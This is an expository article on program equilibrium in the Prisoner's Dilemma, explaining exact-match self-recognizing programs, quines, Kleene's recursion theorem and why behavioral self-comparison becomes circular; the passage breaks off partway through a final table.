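# How cooperative programs that compare themselves with others recognize, or fail to recognize, each other

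## What does a self-comparing program do, and in what game?

In a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing a move. Each program reads the opponent's source code and then chooses its player's move. Economists and computer scientists have studied such games since the 1980s, mostly using the Prisoner's Dilemma. Standard theory predicts that two players who play it once will both defect, but two programs that can read each other may cooperate.

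The simplest programs that manage this are self-comparing programs, which cooperate if and only if the opponent passes a test of sameness with them. The test may be a letter-by-letter comparison of the two programs' texts, or something more demanding, such as an attempt to establish that two differently written programs always act alike. The test determines which opponents a program recognizes, and two self-comparing programs with the same purpose can easily fail to recognize each other.

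### The Prisoner's Dilemma played by programs

In the Prisoner's Dilemma two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, and neither sees the other's choice beforehand. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, uses the following payoffs, with player 1's payoff first in each cell:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
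|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting always scores one point more than cooperating: 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, that is, the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing their own choice alone. Both players end up with 1, although both could have had 3. If the game were repeated, each player could punish a defection in a later round, but it is played only once.

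Some writers defended cooperation in the one-shot game all the same. Anatol Rapoport put forward an argument in 1966 that runs roughly as follows: a rational player who faces another rational player in the same position should expect both of them to reach the same decision, so the real choice is between 3 each and 1 each. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, called this "clearly an unusual argument" and built a model in which it becomes precise. Programs take the place of people, and each program receives the other's code as data. The idea came from the game theorist K. G. Binmore, who had suggested studying players with their Gödel numbers written on their foreheads. (A Gödel number is a single number that encodes the whole text of a program.)

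Let p(q) be the move that program p outputs when given the text of program q as input. If player 1 submits p and player 2 submits q, the moves are p(q) and q(p), and the players receive the payoffs in the table for that pair of moves. Neither program receives the other's output. A program may ignore its input, search it for a particular word, or run it.

If p simulates q to find out what q will do against p, and q likewise simulates p, each simulation starts another inside it and neither program ever produces a move. The rules of the game have to cover this case, and authors have handled it differently. Howard limits the time or the number of program steps. Tennenholtz, in *Program Equilibrium*, uses a small programming language without loops, in which every program stops, and requires programs in richer languages to reach a move whatever the other players submit. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer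 (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, leave the outcome undefined. Oesterheld allows a default move, such as defection, for a program that never halts.

From here on, the default applies, so a program that does not halt counts as defecting. This defines the payoffs in theory, but a referee could not always enforce it, because no procedure can tell for every program and input whether the computation will stop (the halting problem). A real tournament therefore needs something like Howard's limit. A program that only compares two texts avoids this problem, because the comparison ends after finitely many characters.

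### The exact-match program

The exact-match program is the self-comparing program whose test is character-for-character equality:

```
ExactMatch(opponent_source):
    if opponent_source == my_source:
        return Cooperate
    return Defect
```

The name `my_source` stands for the complete text of whichever program is running. Some versions of the game give the program that text. In other versions, a program can reconstruct it from a description stored inside itself. Howard printed a BASIC program that recognizes its own text this way. He called the strategy MIRROR, and later authors call it CliqueBot or Cooperate with Copies.

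Let E be the text of this program, and suppose that both players submit E. Player 1's program receives E as input, compares it with its own text, which is also E, and finds no difference, so it returns Cooperate. Player 2's program runs the same computation on the same input and also returns Cooperate. Each player gets 3.

If player 1 submits E and player 2 submits a text q that differs from E by even one character, the comparison fails and player 1's program defects. Player 2 then gets 0 if q cooperates, 1 if q defects, and an expected payoff between 0 and 1 if q chooses at random. Player 2 can therefore expect at most 1 from a different program, which is less than the 3 it gets by submitting E. The same reasoning applies to player 1. Neither player gains by submitting anything else, so (E, E) is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, or in Tennenholtz's term a program equilibrium.

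In the table, defecting always scores one point more than cooperating if the opponent's move is held fixed. Defection no longer wins in the program game because a player who considers switching programs can hold only the opponent's program fixed, and the move that program outputs depends on the text the player submits. To score 4 against E, a player would need a program that defects against E and that E cooperates with. No such program exists, because E cooperates only with E, and E does not defect against itself.

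Letting programs read each other's source code adds a cooperative equilibrium to the game, but mutual defection remains an equilibrium too. If one player submits the one-line program `return Defect`, no program can earn the other player more than 1, so two copies of `return Defect` are in equilibrium.

Howard compared the two programs in an imaginary tournament with five copies of each, where every player meets every other player once. His payoffs give each player 2 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, so each unconditional defector collects 9 points in nine games. Each MIRROR player collects 13, because it earns 2 points in each of its four games against copies and 1 point, the same as a defector would, in each of its five games against defectors. With the payoffs in the table above, each defector would still collect 9 points, but each MIRROR player would collect 17.

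Several people found this program independently. Preston McAfee, then at the University of Western Ontario, described it in an unpublished 1984 article, *Effective Computability in Economic Decisions*. Howard learned of that article only as his own paper was about to go to print, and added a note about it. The program appears again in Rubinstein's *Modeling Bounded Rationality* (1998) and in Tennenholtz's 2004 paper. Both of these later works also prove a much more general result, known as a folk theorem for program games. Roughly, programs that check each other's text can sustain any payoffs the players can reach by choosing their moves independently, as long as each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could hold them to. In this Prisoner's Dilemma that payoff is 1. Like E, the programs in Tennenholtz's proof play the agreed strategy if all the texts match and otherwise punish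 the player whose text differs.

### Source text and behavior

Tennenholtz traces the idea to John von Neumann's 1945 report on the design of the EDVAC computer, which gave programs a dual role. A program is a set of instructions for a machine, and it is also a file that the same program or another one can read and compare with other files. Tennenholtz's version of the exact-match program begins with the condition `IF P1 = P2`, where P1 and P2 are the two players' programs. This instruction compares the programs as files, without checking what either would do when run.

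That leaves a gap between what a program looks like and what it does. Take these two programs:

```
A(opponent_source):
    return Defect

B(opponent_source):
    if 1 == 2:
        return Cooperate
    return Defect
```

The condition in B is never true, so B defects against every opponent, as A does. The two programs are behaviorally equivalent, meaning that they give the same output on every input, but a character-for-character comparison of their source text still finds them different.

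Two deterministic programs with identical texts give identical outputs on identical inputs, so comparing texts never matches a program with one that behaves differently. It can, however, reject a program that behaves identically but is written differently. Nakayama, in *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma*, regards this as an inefficiency, because the original program defects against one that computes the same function and is "essentially the same". Comparing behavior would remove the inefficiency, but no finite amount of checking can establish in general that two programs agree on all of the infinitely many possible inputs.

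One compromise is to run both texts through a *normalizer*, a procedure that rewrites source code into a standard form, and count them as the same if their standard forms match. For example, a normalizer might delete all comments, which are notes for human readers that the machine ignores.

A *sound normalizer* gives two programs the same standard form only if they are behaviorally equivalent. Deleting comments is sound in a language where a program receives the opponent's text but has no command for looking up its own, because a comment then cannot affect its program's output. Nakayama works in such a setting, and treats programs as the same if they differ only in idle instructions added at the end. A normalizer that kept only the first line of every program would be unsound, since programs with the same first line can behave differently. A sound normalizer may still give equivalent programs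 different standard forms, as deleting comments does with A and B.

A program's *acceptance set* is the set of opponents with which it cooperates. The acceptance set of the exact-match program E contains only E. The acceptance sets of A and B are empty.

### One extra space

Let E′ be the exact-match program with one additional space after the word `return` in its last line. The machine ignores the space when it carries out the instructions. But `my_source` in E′ now stands for a text with the extra space in it, and that is enough to separate the two programs:

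| | Opponent is E | Opponent is E′ |
|---|---|---|
| **Move of E** | Cooperate | Defect |
| **Move of E′** | Defect | Cooperate |

When E meets E′, both defect and each player gets 1, although two copies of either program would have gotten 3 each. This outcome is *mutual rejection*, in which two self-comparing programs defect against each other even though each would cooperate with its own copy.

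The table also shows why soundness needs the condition stated above. E and E′ are not behaviorally equivalent, since one cooperates with E and the other does not. In a language where a program can read its own text, even a normalizer that only deletes extra spaces is unsound, because a program may behave differently depending on whether a space is present.

Howard already noted that anyone can insert a few extra spaces in his BASIC program, make the matching change in the text stored inside it, and obtain another program that recognizes itself. A population of such variants would consist of many types that cooperate within their type and defect against other types, "although the differences between types are minute". Cooper and colleagues make the same complaint about CliqueBot, and add that a slightly different version might well come from someone in a different community. The exact-match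 program also fails to cooperate with programs built on other principles. It defects against all four that Oesterheld considers, which he and other researchers designed to cooperate more robustly, and they defect against it.

The equilibrium proof applies equally to E, E′ and every other variant that accepts only its own text, so there are endlessly many cooperative equilibria, and the proof gives players no reason to prefer one. As our own illustration, suppose that both players know the same n variants and each picks one at random with equal probability. They pick the same one with probability 1/n and get 3 each. Otherwise they get 1 each. The expected payoff is 1 + 2/n, which is 2 for two variants and 1.02 for a hundred. If E meets E′, either player would have done better by submitting the other's program, but in a one-shot game neither can switch afterwards.

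Loosening the test is an obvious response, but it can easily leave the program open to exploitation. Suppose a program cooperates whenever the opponent's text *contains* its own, so that additions before or after make no difference. An opponent can then submit a program that begins with `return Defect`, followed by a complete copy of the first program that never runs. The first program finds its own text and cooperates, so its player gets 0 and the opponent gets 4. Howard thought it "a genuine problem" how a program could cooperate with a wider range of opponents without being exploited by those that do not count it as one of their own type.

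## How does a program obtain its own source code?

The exact-match program compares the opponent's text with `my_source`, its own complete text. The programmer cannot supply that text by the most obvious method, copying it into the program in quotation marks, because the program would have to be longer than itself. If the program is n characters long, the quoted text takes up n characters, the quotation marks take up two more, and the instruction that compares the quotation with the opponent's text takes up still more. Adding the missing characters to the quotation does not help, because the program grows by at least as much.

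This argument shows that a program can't *contain* its whole text as a quotation. It might still be able to *produce* its own text, because a program's output can be longer than the program. For example, the Python expression `"ab" * 1000` has 11 characters and produces 2,000. A program can also avoid the problem by receiving its text from outside.

### Text from the environment

The system that runs the game can pass each program its own text as an extra input. The first line of the exact-match program then becomes `ExactMatch(my_source, opponent_source):`, and the other lines stay the same. The program compares any two texts it is given, and nothing in it refers to itself. It recognizes itself only because the game's rules make the first input always the text of the running program. Oesterheld generally assumes such a rule, and his version of the program lists "this program" as one of its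 inputs.

In the programming language that Tennenholtz defines, a program can refer to its own text by name. His program for the Prisoner's Dilemma needs only `P1` and `P2`, the names of the two players' programs, because the comparison `P1 = P2` gives the same answer for both players. `MY PROGRAM` refers to the text of whichever program is running. It appears in his proof for games with any number of players, where each program checks every other player's text against its own. That proof also needs `MY INDEX`, which gives the number of the player using the program, because all the players submit the same text but may have different parts to play, and the text alone doesn't identify which player the program is acting for.

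A program can also read its own file. Tennenholtz remarks that any programmer can easily write a program that reads itself as a file and prints the contents. In Python, the instruction `open(__file__).read()` usually returns the text of the running program. It works only if the program was started from a file, and it returns the right text only if nobody has changed the file since then.

Some versions of the game don't provide such help, so the program has to produce its own text. Rubinstein gives each player's program a description of the opponent but not of itself, because he finds it less natural to assume that a player has a description of itself. Howard likewise gives each program only the opponent's text as data.

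### A quine, line by line

A quine is a program that reconstructs its own source text from a description stored inside it, without reading its own file. Douglas Hofstadter coined the name in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), after the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine, who had studied indirect self-reference. The usual exercise is to write a program that prints its own text. Here is one in Python:

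```
data = 'data = @\nprint(data.replace("@", repr(data), 1))'
print(data.replace("@", repr(data), 1))
```

The first line stores a piece of text under the name `data`. Inside quotation marks, Python reads `\n` as a line break, so the stored text consists of two lines:

```
data = @
print(data.replace("@", repr(data), 1))
```

The program reconstructs its source from a stored text called its *embedded self-copy*. This text is the program's source with an @ sign where the stored text belongs.

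The second line of the program fills the gap. The function `repr` returns a text as a programmer would type it in code, with quotation marks around it and `\n` in place of each line break. Then `data.replace("@", repr(data), 1)` copies the stored text, replacing the first @ sign with this quoted form. The 1 limits the replacement to that sign. Without it, Python would also replace the @ sign in the second line of the stored text, and the result would no longer match the program's source code.

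The first line of the output is therefore `data = ` followed by the stored text in quotation marks, which is the first line of the program. The second line of the output is the second line of the stored text, which is also the second line of the program. The output matches the source exactly if the file ends with a line break, since `print` adds one.

The code uses the stored text twice, unquoted as the instructions of the finished program and quoted as the data that those instructions work on. This is how the quine avoids the problem of length. The program has 98 characters, not counting the final line break, but it only needs to quote the stored text, which consists of the 48 characters outside the gap-filling data (including @). It also contains a rule for putting that quotation into the gap.

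### From a quine to an exact-match program

To obtain an exact-match program, we replace the instruction that prints the reconstructed text with one that compares it with the opponent's text. The stored text has to change in the same way:

```
def move(opponent_source):
    data = 'def move(opponent_source):\n    data = @\n    my_source = data.replace("@", repr(data), 1)\n    if opponent_source == my_source:\n        return "Cooperate"\n    return "Defect"\n'
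    my_source = data.replace("@", repr(data), 1)
    if opponent_source == my_source:
        return "Cooperate"
    return "Defect"
```

Let Q be the text of this program, including the final line break. When Q runs, it fills the gap in its stored text and obtains Q, so it cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against every other text. The equilibrium proof for the exact-match program therefore applies to Q unchanged.

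The same method works for programs that do something else with their source code. One program that Oesterheld studies usually runs the opponent's program and copies its move. It needs its own source code to give to the opponent's program as input. Oesterheld had earlier published a quining version of this program in a dialect of Lisp.

### Howard's program and Rubinstein's

Howard first explains his construction as a set of instructions in English. They tell the reader to check that the first part of a proposed algorithm matches a certain quoted text, and that the rest is the same text in quotation marks. If both checks succeed, the reader should declare the proposed algorithm the same as the instructions. The quoted text comes at the end and is a word-for-word copy of the instructions before it.

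These instructions take the candidate apart and check each part against the quotation, without ever putting together a complete copy of themselves. This gives the same result as producing the whole text and then comparing it with the candidate.

Howard's BASIC program works this way too. It has 37 numbered lines. Lines 10 to 180 are instructions, lines 190 to 360 repeat those instructions as stored data, each after the word `DATA`, and line 370 marks the end. The program reads its opponent one line at a time and goes through its stored data twice:

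1. On the first pass, it puts a line number and a space in front of each stored item and compares the result with the opponent's next line. This checks the opponent's lines 10 to 180.
2. It then returns to the start of the stored data and goes through it again, this time putting a line number and the word `DATA` in front of each item. This checks lines 190 to 360.
3. Finally, it checks that line 370 contains only the word `END`.

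For example, the stored item `PRINT "Same Program"` has to match the opponent's line 170 on the first pass and its line 350 on the second. If any line differs, the program prints "Different Program" and stops. If every line matches, it prints "Same Program". To play the Prisoner's Dilemma, it would cooperate if every line matched and defect otherwise.

McAfee's 1984 program also used quining to cooperate only with an identical opponent. Rubinstein follows Howard's presentation but restates the construction for a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. His machine has four commands. The first writes the text of the other three onto the tape. The second checks that the opponent also has four commands and that its last three match the text on the tape. The third checks that the opponent's first command writes that same text. The fourth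 cooperates if both checks succeed and defects otherwise. The last three commands appear twice in the machine's description, once as commands and once as the text that the first command writes.

### The recursion theorem

These constructions depend on the details of English, BASIC, Python or a Turing machine. In 1938, the American logician Stephen Kleene proved a more general result. It implies that every general-purpose programming language allows similar constructions, and that a program can use its own text in any computable way. In *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*, Moschovakis calls the result a "little gem" and notes that Kleene stated and proved it in two lines of a short note.

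As before, let e(x) be the output of program e on input x, and let a(z, x) be the output of a two-input program a on z and x. Some computations never finish, so an equation between two computations means that both give the same output or that neither gives any. Textbooks usually number the programs and write φₑ(x) for e(x), but the argument doesn't depend on the numbering.

The recursion theorem can then be put as follows:

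> For every computable function f(z, x), there is a program e such that e(x) = f(e, x) for every input x.

The procedure f takes the text of a program, z, and the text of an opponent, x. The program e receives only x, but it returns what f would return given the same x and with the text of e as z.

The proof needs one other result, the *parameter theorem*, also known as the s-m-n theorem. It concerns programs with two inputs, and the part needed here is this:

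> There is a computable procedure S that takes any two-input program a and any value z, always finishes, and returns a one-input program S(a, z) such that S(a, z)(x) = a(z, x) for every x.

S writes the value z into the program a, so that only x remains to be supplied. For example, we can treat the stored text in Q as a two-input program in which the @ sign marks the place for the first input. To fix that input at z, we replace the @ sign with z in quotation marks, so S(a, z) is the text that `a.replace("@", repr(z), 1)` returns.

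To prove the recursion theorem, take any computable function f and consider the following procedure for two inputs z and x: compute S(z, z), then compute f(S(z, z), x). Both steps are computable, so some two-input program carries them out. Call this program a. By its definition,

```
a(z, x) = f(S(z, z), x)    for all z and x.
```

Now let e be the program S(a, a), which results from writing the text of a into a itself. For every input x,

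```
e(x) = S(a, a)(x)       because e is S(a, a)
     = a(a, x)          by the parameter theorem
     = f(S(a, a), x)    by the definition of a, with z = a
     = f(e, x)          because S(a, a) is e.
```

This completes the proof, which is essentially the one in *The Kleene Recursion Theorem*. The proof also shows how to construct e by writing the two-input program a and then applying S once.

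To obtain an exact-match program, let f be the function

```
f(z, x) = Cooperate    if x = z
          Defect       otherwise.
```

Let f(y, x) be "cooperate" if the texts y and x are identical and "defect" otherwise. A program can compute f by comparing the two finite texts, so the recursion theorem provides a program e with e(x) = f(e, x). This program cooperates if the other program's source code, x, is identical to its own and defects otherwise. It always reaches a move because f gives an answer for every pair of texts.

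For this f, the construction in the proof gives the Python program again. The two-input program a corresponds to the stored text in Q, with its @ sign still in place. The instruction `data.replace("@", repr(data), 1)` writes the stored text into itself, which computes S(a, a). The result is Q, so Q is e. The two a's in S(a, a) correspond to the two uses of the stored text, once as instructions and once as quoted data.

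Nakayama, in *Mutual Cooperation and Unilateral Altruism in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, uses the recursion theorem to prove that self-recognizing programs exist, and contrasts this with Howard's method of writing one out directly. Nakayama applies the theorem to any relation K between two programs that a fixed procedure can decide in finitely many steps. For each such K, some program cooperates with exactly those opponents to which it stands in relation K. If K is equality, this is the exact-match program. Nakayama also notes that when f gives an answer for every pair of inputs, infinitely many programs e satisfy e(x) = f(e, x).

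The theorem also explains why it matters little whether the environment gives a program its own text. For any program that receives its own text z and its opponent's text x and outputs f(z, x), the theorem provides a program with text e that receives only x but outputs f(e, x), as if it had also been given its own text. Oesterheld accordingly remarks that all of his results would still hold if programs could access only their opponents' source code.

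A program also does not need to be able to simulate other programs to obtain its own text. The proof uses only S, which inserts one text into another, and whatever computation f requires. It therefore applies even to languages in which every program stops, provided that their programs can carry out these steps.

### Rogers's fixed-point theorem

A closely related result, due to Hartley Rogers, often goes by the same name. It concerns procedures that turn one program into another:

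> Let h be a computable procedure that takes any program, always finishes and returns a program. Then there is a program e such that e and h(e) are behaviorally equivalent.

Suppose, for example, that h inserts an extra space after every `return`. The program `return Defect` is one such e, because it defects against everyone both before and after the change. Here e and h(e) have different texts, and neither uses its own text. Rogers's theorem thus guarantees that some program behaves the same after a given transformation. An exact-match program needs to behave as if it had received its own text, and Kleene's theorem guarantees that a program can do this.

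Each theorem nevertheless follows easily from the other. To derive Rogers's theorem from Kleene's, let f(z, x) be the result of computing h(z) and running that program on x. Kleene's theorem provides a program e with e(x) = f(e, x), which is the output of h(e) on x, so e and h(e) agree on every input. This derivation does require a program that can run other programs.

To go the other way, let f be any computable function of two inputs, let b be a program that computes it, and let h(z) = S(b, z). Rogers's theorem provides a program e that is behaviorally equivalent to S(b, e). Then

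```
e(x) = S(b, e)(x) = b(e, x) = f(e, x),
```

as Kleene's theorem requires.

### The text is available, the result is not

A quining program has its complete text before it chooses a move. It obtains the text by copying a stored string and filling one gap, which takes the same few steps against every opponent. The text contains all of the program's instructions but not the move they will produce.

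A program that tries to find out its own move by running its own source code on the opponent's source code never gets an answer. The copy it runs contains the same instruction, so that copy starts another, and so on without end. This happens even if the program has the correct source code.

The recursion theorem does not remove this difficulty, because it guarantees that a program exists but not that the program ever stops. Let f(z, x) be the result of running z on x and then choosing the opposite move. This function is computable, though it gives no answer when z never stops on x. The theorem gives a program e such that e(x) = f(e, x), which is the opposite of e(x). No move is its own opposite, so e never produces a move, whatever its input.

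Rubinstein describes a program that uses its own source code to predict its opponent's move. To obtain the code, it goes through a list of all possible programs, checking each one until it recognizes itself. It then runs the opponent's program with this code as input and outputs the same move. The prediction is correct whenever the opponent reaches a move, but if the opponent never stops, neither does the predictor. When the predictor meets its own copy, the two simulate each other forever and neither makes a move.

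### When the self-copy is out of date

A program's embedded copy of its source does not change automatically when the program is edited. If a programmer adds a space after the last `return` in Q but forgets to make the same change in `data`, the resulting program, R, still fills the gap in the old stored text and obtains Q. R therefore compares its opponents with Q instead of with its own source, so it cooperates with Q and defects against everything else, including copies of itself.

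Q and R are behaviorally equivalent, since each cooperates only with Q. But Q defects against R because R's text has an extra space, so R cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. R is no longer a self-comparing program, because it checks whether its opponent is the same as Q.

The opposite mistake is to add the space in `data` but leave the code below it unchanged. Let T be the resulting text, and let Q′ be the program with the change in both places. T fills the gap in the new stored text, and the result is the complete text of Q′. T therefore compares its opponents with a newer version of itself, which may not even exist yet. The table, derived here from the definitions, lists the four combinations:

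| Program | Code | Embedded self-copy | Only opponent it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Q** | old | old | Q |
| **R** | new | old | Q |
| **T** | old | new | Q′ |
| **Q′** | new | new | Q′ |

The last column depends only on the embedded self-copy. This holds for any change to the code that leaves the reconstruction, comparison and resulting moves intact. Only Q and Q′, in which the code and the self-copy agree, accept their own copies.

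The same mistake is possible in Howard's BASIC program. If someone adds a space after `PRINT` in line 170 but doesn't change line 350, the program still prints "Same Program" when it reads Howard's original listing. When it reads its own new listing, it finds a difference at line 170 and prints "Different Program".

A program with an out-of-date self-copy runs without an error message and returns a legal move against every opponent, so its author may not notice the mistake. The author can detect it by running the program on its own complete text, because a correct exact-match program will cooperate and R will defect. The author can prevent it by editing only the text with the @ sign and generating the finished program from it with `text.replace("@", repr(text), 1)`. This applies procedure S from the recursion theorem, and any change to the text appears in both the code and the self-copy.

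If the environment supplies the source as an extra input, the program does not need to contain a copy of itself that the programmer must remember to update. The programmer can add a space anywhere, and the program will receive the new text the next time it runs. A program that reads its own file can get the wrong source if someone edits the file after the program has started but before it reads the file. The old instructions are still running, but the program compares its opponents with a newer version of itself, as T does.

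## Why is it circular to ask whether another program behaves like me?

The exact-match program rejects an opponent whose text differs from its own by a single space. The natural fix is to compare what the two programs do instead of their texts. In *Program Equilibrium—A Program Reasoning Approach*, van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013) state this rule as "I'll cooperate if his program has the same behaviour as mine". They also write it as a program that compares the meanings of the two texts, where a text's meaning is the function it computes from inputs to moves.

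They then drop the idea. A realistic programming language has no instruction that returns a program's meaning. Rice's theorem is a separate obstacle, since it implies that no procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent. Even if a language had such an instruction, the rule would not settle what the program does when it meets another program built on the same rule.

### Two consistent answers

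Let P be a program that follows the rule:

```
P(x) = Cooperate    if x(y) = P(y) for every program y
       Defect       otherwise.
```

P's moves appear on both sides, so this is an equation they have to satisfy. An equation can have one solution, several or none.

To avoid other difficulties at first, suppose the game admits only five programs: `return Cooperate`, `return Defect`, the exact-match program E, P, and a second program P′ that follows P's rule with P′ in place of P. The texts of P and P′ may differ by only one space. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses games of this kind, in which the set of admissible programs is finite and every program reaches a move against every other.

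Four of P's five moves have only one possible value:

- P cooperates with its own copy, because every program is equivalent to itself.
- P defects against `return Defect`, because that program defects against P, whereas P cooperates with P.
- P defects against `return Cooperate`, because that program cooperates with `return Defect`, whereas P does not.
- P defects against E, because E defects against P, whereas P cooperates with P.

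The same holds for P′, with P and P′ swapped. Only their moves against each other remain, and these depend on whether the two programs are equivalent. The argument below, derived here from the definitions, shows that either answer is consistent.

Suppose P and P′ are equivalent. Then any program equivalent to one is equivalent to the other, so P and P′ accept the same programs. This makes them equivalent, as we supposed.

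Now suppose that they are not equivalent. P still accepts P. But P′ accepts only programs equivalent to P′, so it rejects P. The two programs make different moves against P, so they are not equivalent, as we supposed.

| | Against P | Against P′ |
|---|---|---|
| **P, if they are equivalent** | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| **P′, if they are equivalent** | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| **P, if they are not** | Cooperate | Defect |
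| **P′, if they are not** | Defect | Cooperate |

When P meets P′, each player gets 3 under the first answer. Under the second, each gets 1 because the programs reject each other, just as two exact-match programs do when they differ by a space.

The sentence "This sentence is true" has the same structure. If we assume it is true, its claim holds, and if we assume it is false, its claim fails, so either assumption is consistent. No further fact about the sentence could settle whether it is true.

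Adding more programs that follow the rule makes the definition even less informative. We can divide the programs into groups any way we like and let each one accept exactly the members of its own group. Programs in the same group then make the same moves, and programs in different groups do not, so every division satisfies the rule. The rule has 2 solutions for two such programs, 5 for three, 15 for four and 52 for five.

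Van der Hoek and his coauthors study a simpler kind of mutual dependence, in which each program sets a condition on the players' moves instead of on the opponent's whole behavior. They call an outcome *coherent* if every move in it fits the condition in that player's program. When each program cooperates if and only if the other does, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both coherent. When player 1's program cooperates if and only if player 1 cooperates, either move by player 1 fits, whatever player 2 does. When that program cooperates if and only if player 1 defects, no outcome is coherent.

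Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge see nothing wrong with having several coherent outcomes or none, since a game can also have several Nash equilibria. But a Nash equilibrium describes choices that players might make, while a submitted program has to output one move. Neither coherence nor the equation for P depends on the players' payoffs, so nothing in the rule favors the answer that gives each player 3.

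If the game admits every program in a general-purpose language, the equation for P has no solution. This argument, too, is derived here. Let V be a program that defects against its own copy and, against any other opponent, runs P and makes the same move. The recursion theorem guarantees that V exists. V and P agree on every opponent except possibly V itself, and V defects against V. So V is equivalent to P exactly if P defects against V. But by the rule, P cooperates with V exactly if V is equivalent to P. P therefore cooperates with V exactly if it defects against V, which is impossible. So at best, a real program can follow the rule against only some opponents.

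### The test that never ends

The obvious way to find out whether two programs behave alike is to run both on the same opponents and compare their moves. Nobody can run them on infinitely many opponents, but two test opponents are enough to show what goes wrong:

```
M(opponent_source):
    if opponent_source == my_source:
        return Cooperate
    for test in [my_source, "return Defect"]:
        if run(my_source, test) != run(opponent_source, test):
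            return Defect
    return Cooperate
```

Here `run(a, b)` runs program a with the text b as input and returns its move. M first checks whether the other program is an exact copy of itself, and accepts at once if it is. Without this check, M would never finish against its own copy, because finding out what M does against M would require running M on M again.

M handles the easy opponents correctly. It defects against `return Defect` and against E, because both fail the first test by defecting against M. It also defects against `return Cooperate`, which passes the first test but fails the second by cooperating with `return Defect`.

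Now let M′ be M with one extra space. When M meets M′, the following happens:

1. M finds that the texts differ and begins the first test, with M as the test opponent. M cooperates with M. To compare, M has to run M′ on M.
2. The simulated M′ finds that the texts differ and begins its own first test, with M′ as the test opponent. M′ cooperates with M′. To compare, M′ has to run M on M′.
3. This is the computation that began in step 1, so the steps repeat without end.

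The same happens when M′ meets M. Neither program produces a move, and the game counts a program that never stops as defecting, so each player gets 1. This result agrees with the second consistent answer only because of that rule.

Suppose a referee stops the chain of nested runs at the thousandth and supplies the missing move. If the referee supplies Defect, the program one level up compares Cooperate with Defect, finds a difference and defects. Each program above it does the same, up to the original M. If the referee supplies Cooperate, the program one level up finds no difference in the first test. It also finds none in the second, since M and M′ both defect against `return Defect`. So it cooperates, and so does every program above it. The final move is always the referee's guess, because running the programs adds no information about which answer is right.

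Rubinstein's predictor gets into the same regress when it meets its own copy. In a 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld points out that a program that copies its opponent's move would work if one player submitted it first and the other then chose a program, because the second player would have a reason to cooperate. The post *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* distinguishes these cases by how information flows between two decisions: neither depends on the other, one depends on the other, or each depends on the other, which the post describes as a time loop.

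Duclaux and colleagues say they concentrate on programs that search for proofs about each other because programs that run each other risk infinite recursion. Programs that search for proofs appear to face a similar circularity, but Löb's theorem, a result in logic, lets some of them escape it.

Comparing finished texts causes no regress, because E's move depends on the two texts, which both exist in full before either program runs. Van der Hoek and his coauthors prove a general result of this kind for their own programs. If the graph of which decisions depend on which others has no cycle, there is exactly one coherent outcome. The proof first settles the decisions that depend on no others, then those that depend only on decisions already settled, and so on until none are left. This method can't start with M and M′, because M's move against M′ depends on M′'s move against M, which depends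 on M's move against M′.

### "If equal, cooperate" and "if different, defect"

In the interview, Oesterheld gives an example of how little it takes to break exact matching. One person writes a program that cooperates if the two programs are equal and otherwise defects. Another writes one that defects if they are different and otherwise cooperates. The first is the exact-match program E. The second, which we can call N, looks like this:

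```
N(opponent_source):
    if opponent_source != my_source:
        return Defect
    return Cooperate
```

The two authors seem to have had the same idea and written it down in a different order. It is tempting to conclude that E and N behave identically and that only a superficial comparison of texts keeps them apart. But Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, points out that they behave differently. The moves bear him out:

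| | Against E | Against N | Against any other program |
|---|---|---|---|
| **E** | Cooperate | Defect | Defect |
| **N** | Defect | Cooperate | Defect |

E and N act the same way toward every opponent except E and N themselves. That difference means they are not behaviorally equivalent, so even if a program compared behavior perfectly instead of comparing texts, it would not treat them as the same.

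Before `my_source` has a value, E and N compute the same function of two inputs, their own text and the opponent's. They cooperate if the two inputs are equal and otherwise defect. Once each receives its own text as the first input, they compute different functions of the opponent's text, because their own texts are different.

This complicates Oesterheld's favored principle that a program's move should depend on how its opponent behaves, not on how the opponent is written. A program that follows this principle may still treat E and N differently, because they behave differently.

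Suppose both programs compare behavior instead of text. P cooperates if its opponent behaves as P does and otherwise defects, while P′ defects if its opponent behaves differently from P′ and otherwise cooperates. With exact matching, the answer to "are they equivalent?" was a definite no, but now both yes and no are consistent answers.

### Leaving self-comparing programs out of the test

E and N behave differently only when the opponent is E or N, and P and P′ can behave differently only if they treat each other differently from their own copies. An obvious way to avoid the circularity is to compare two programs only by their moves against plain opponents, which don't compare themselves with other programs. Examples are `return Cooperate`, `return Defect`, and a program Oesterheld mentions in the interview that cooperates if the fifth character of the opponent's text is an "a".

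On this test E and N count as the same, because each accepts only its own text and so defects against every plain opponent. But `return Defect` also defects against every plain opponent. A program that accepted every opponent whose moves against plain opponents matched E's would therefore cooperate with `return Defect` as well as with E and N. Against `return Defect`, its player would get 0 and the opponent would get 4.

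M could exclude `return Defect` by also requiring its opponent, M′, to cooperate with M. But to check this, M has to run M′ on M, which brings back the regress.

So far the standard of comparison has been E. If a program uses its own behavior as the standard, leaving self-comparing programs out of the test can even produce a contradiction. Let G be a program that cooperates with exactly those opponents that make the same moves as G against `return Cooperate` and `return Defect`. G's own moves against these two opponents can take four forms, and none of them satisfies the rule, as this table, derived here, shows:

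| G's moves against `return Cooperate` and `return Defect` | Which of the two makes the same moves? | Moves that G's rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, Cooperate | `return Cooperate` | Cooperate, Defect |
| Cooperate, Defect | neither | Defect, Defect |
| Defect, Cooperate | neither | Defect, Defect |
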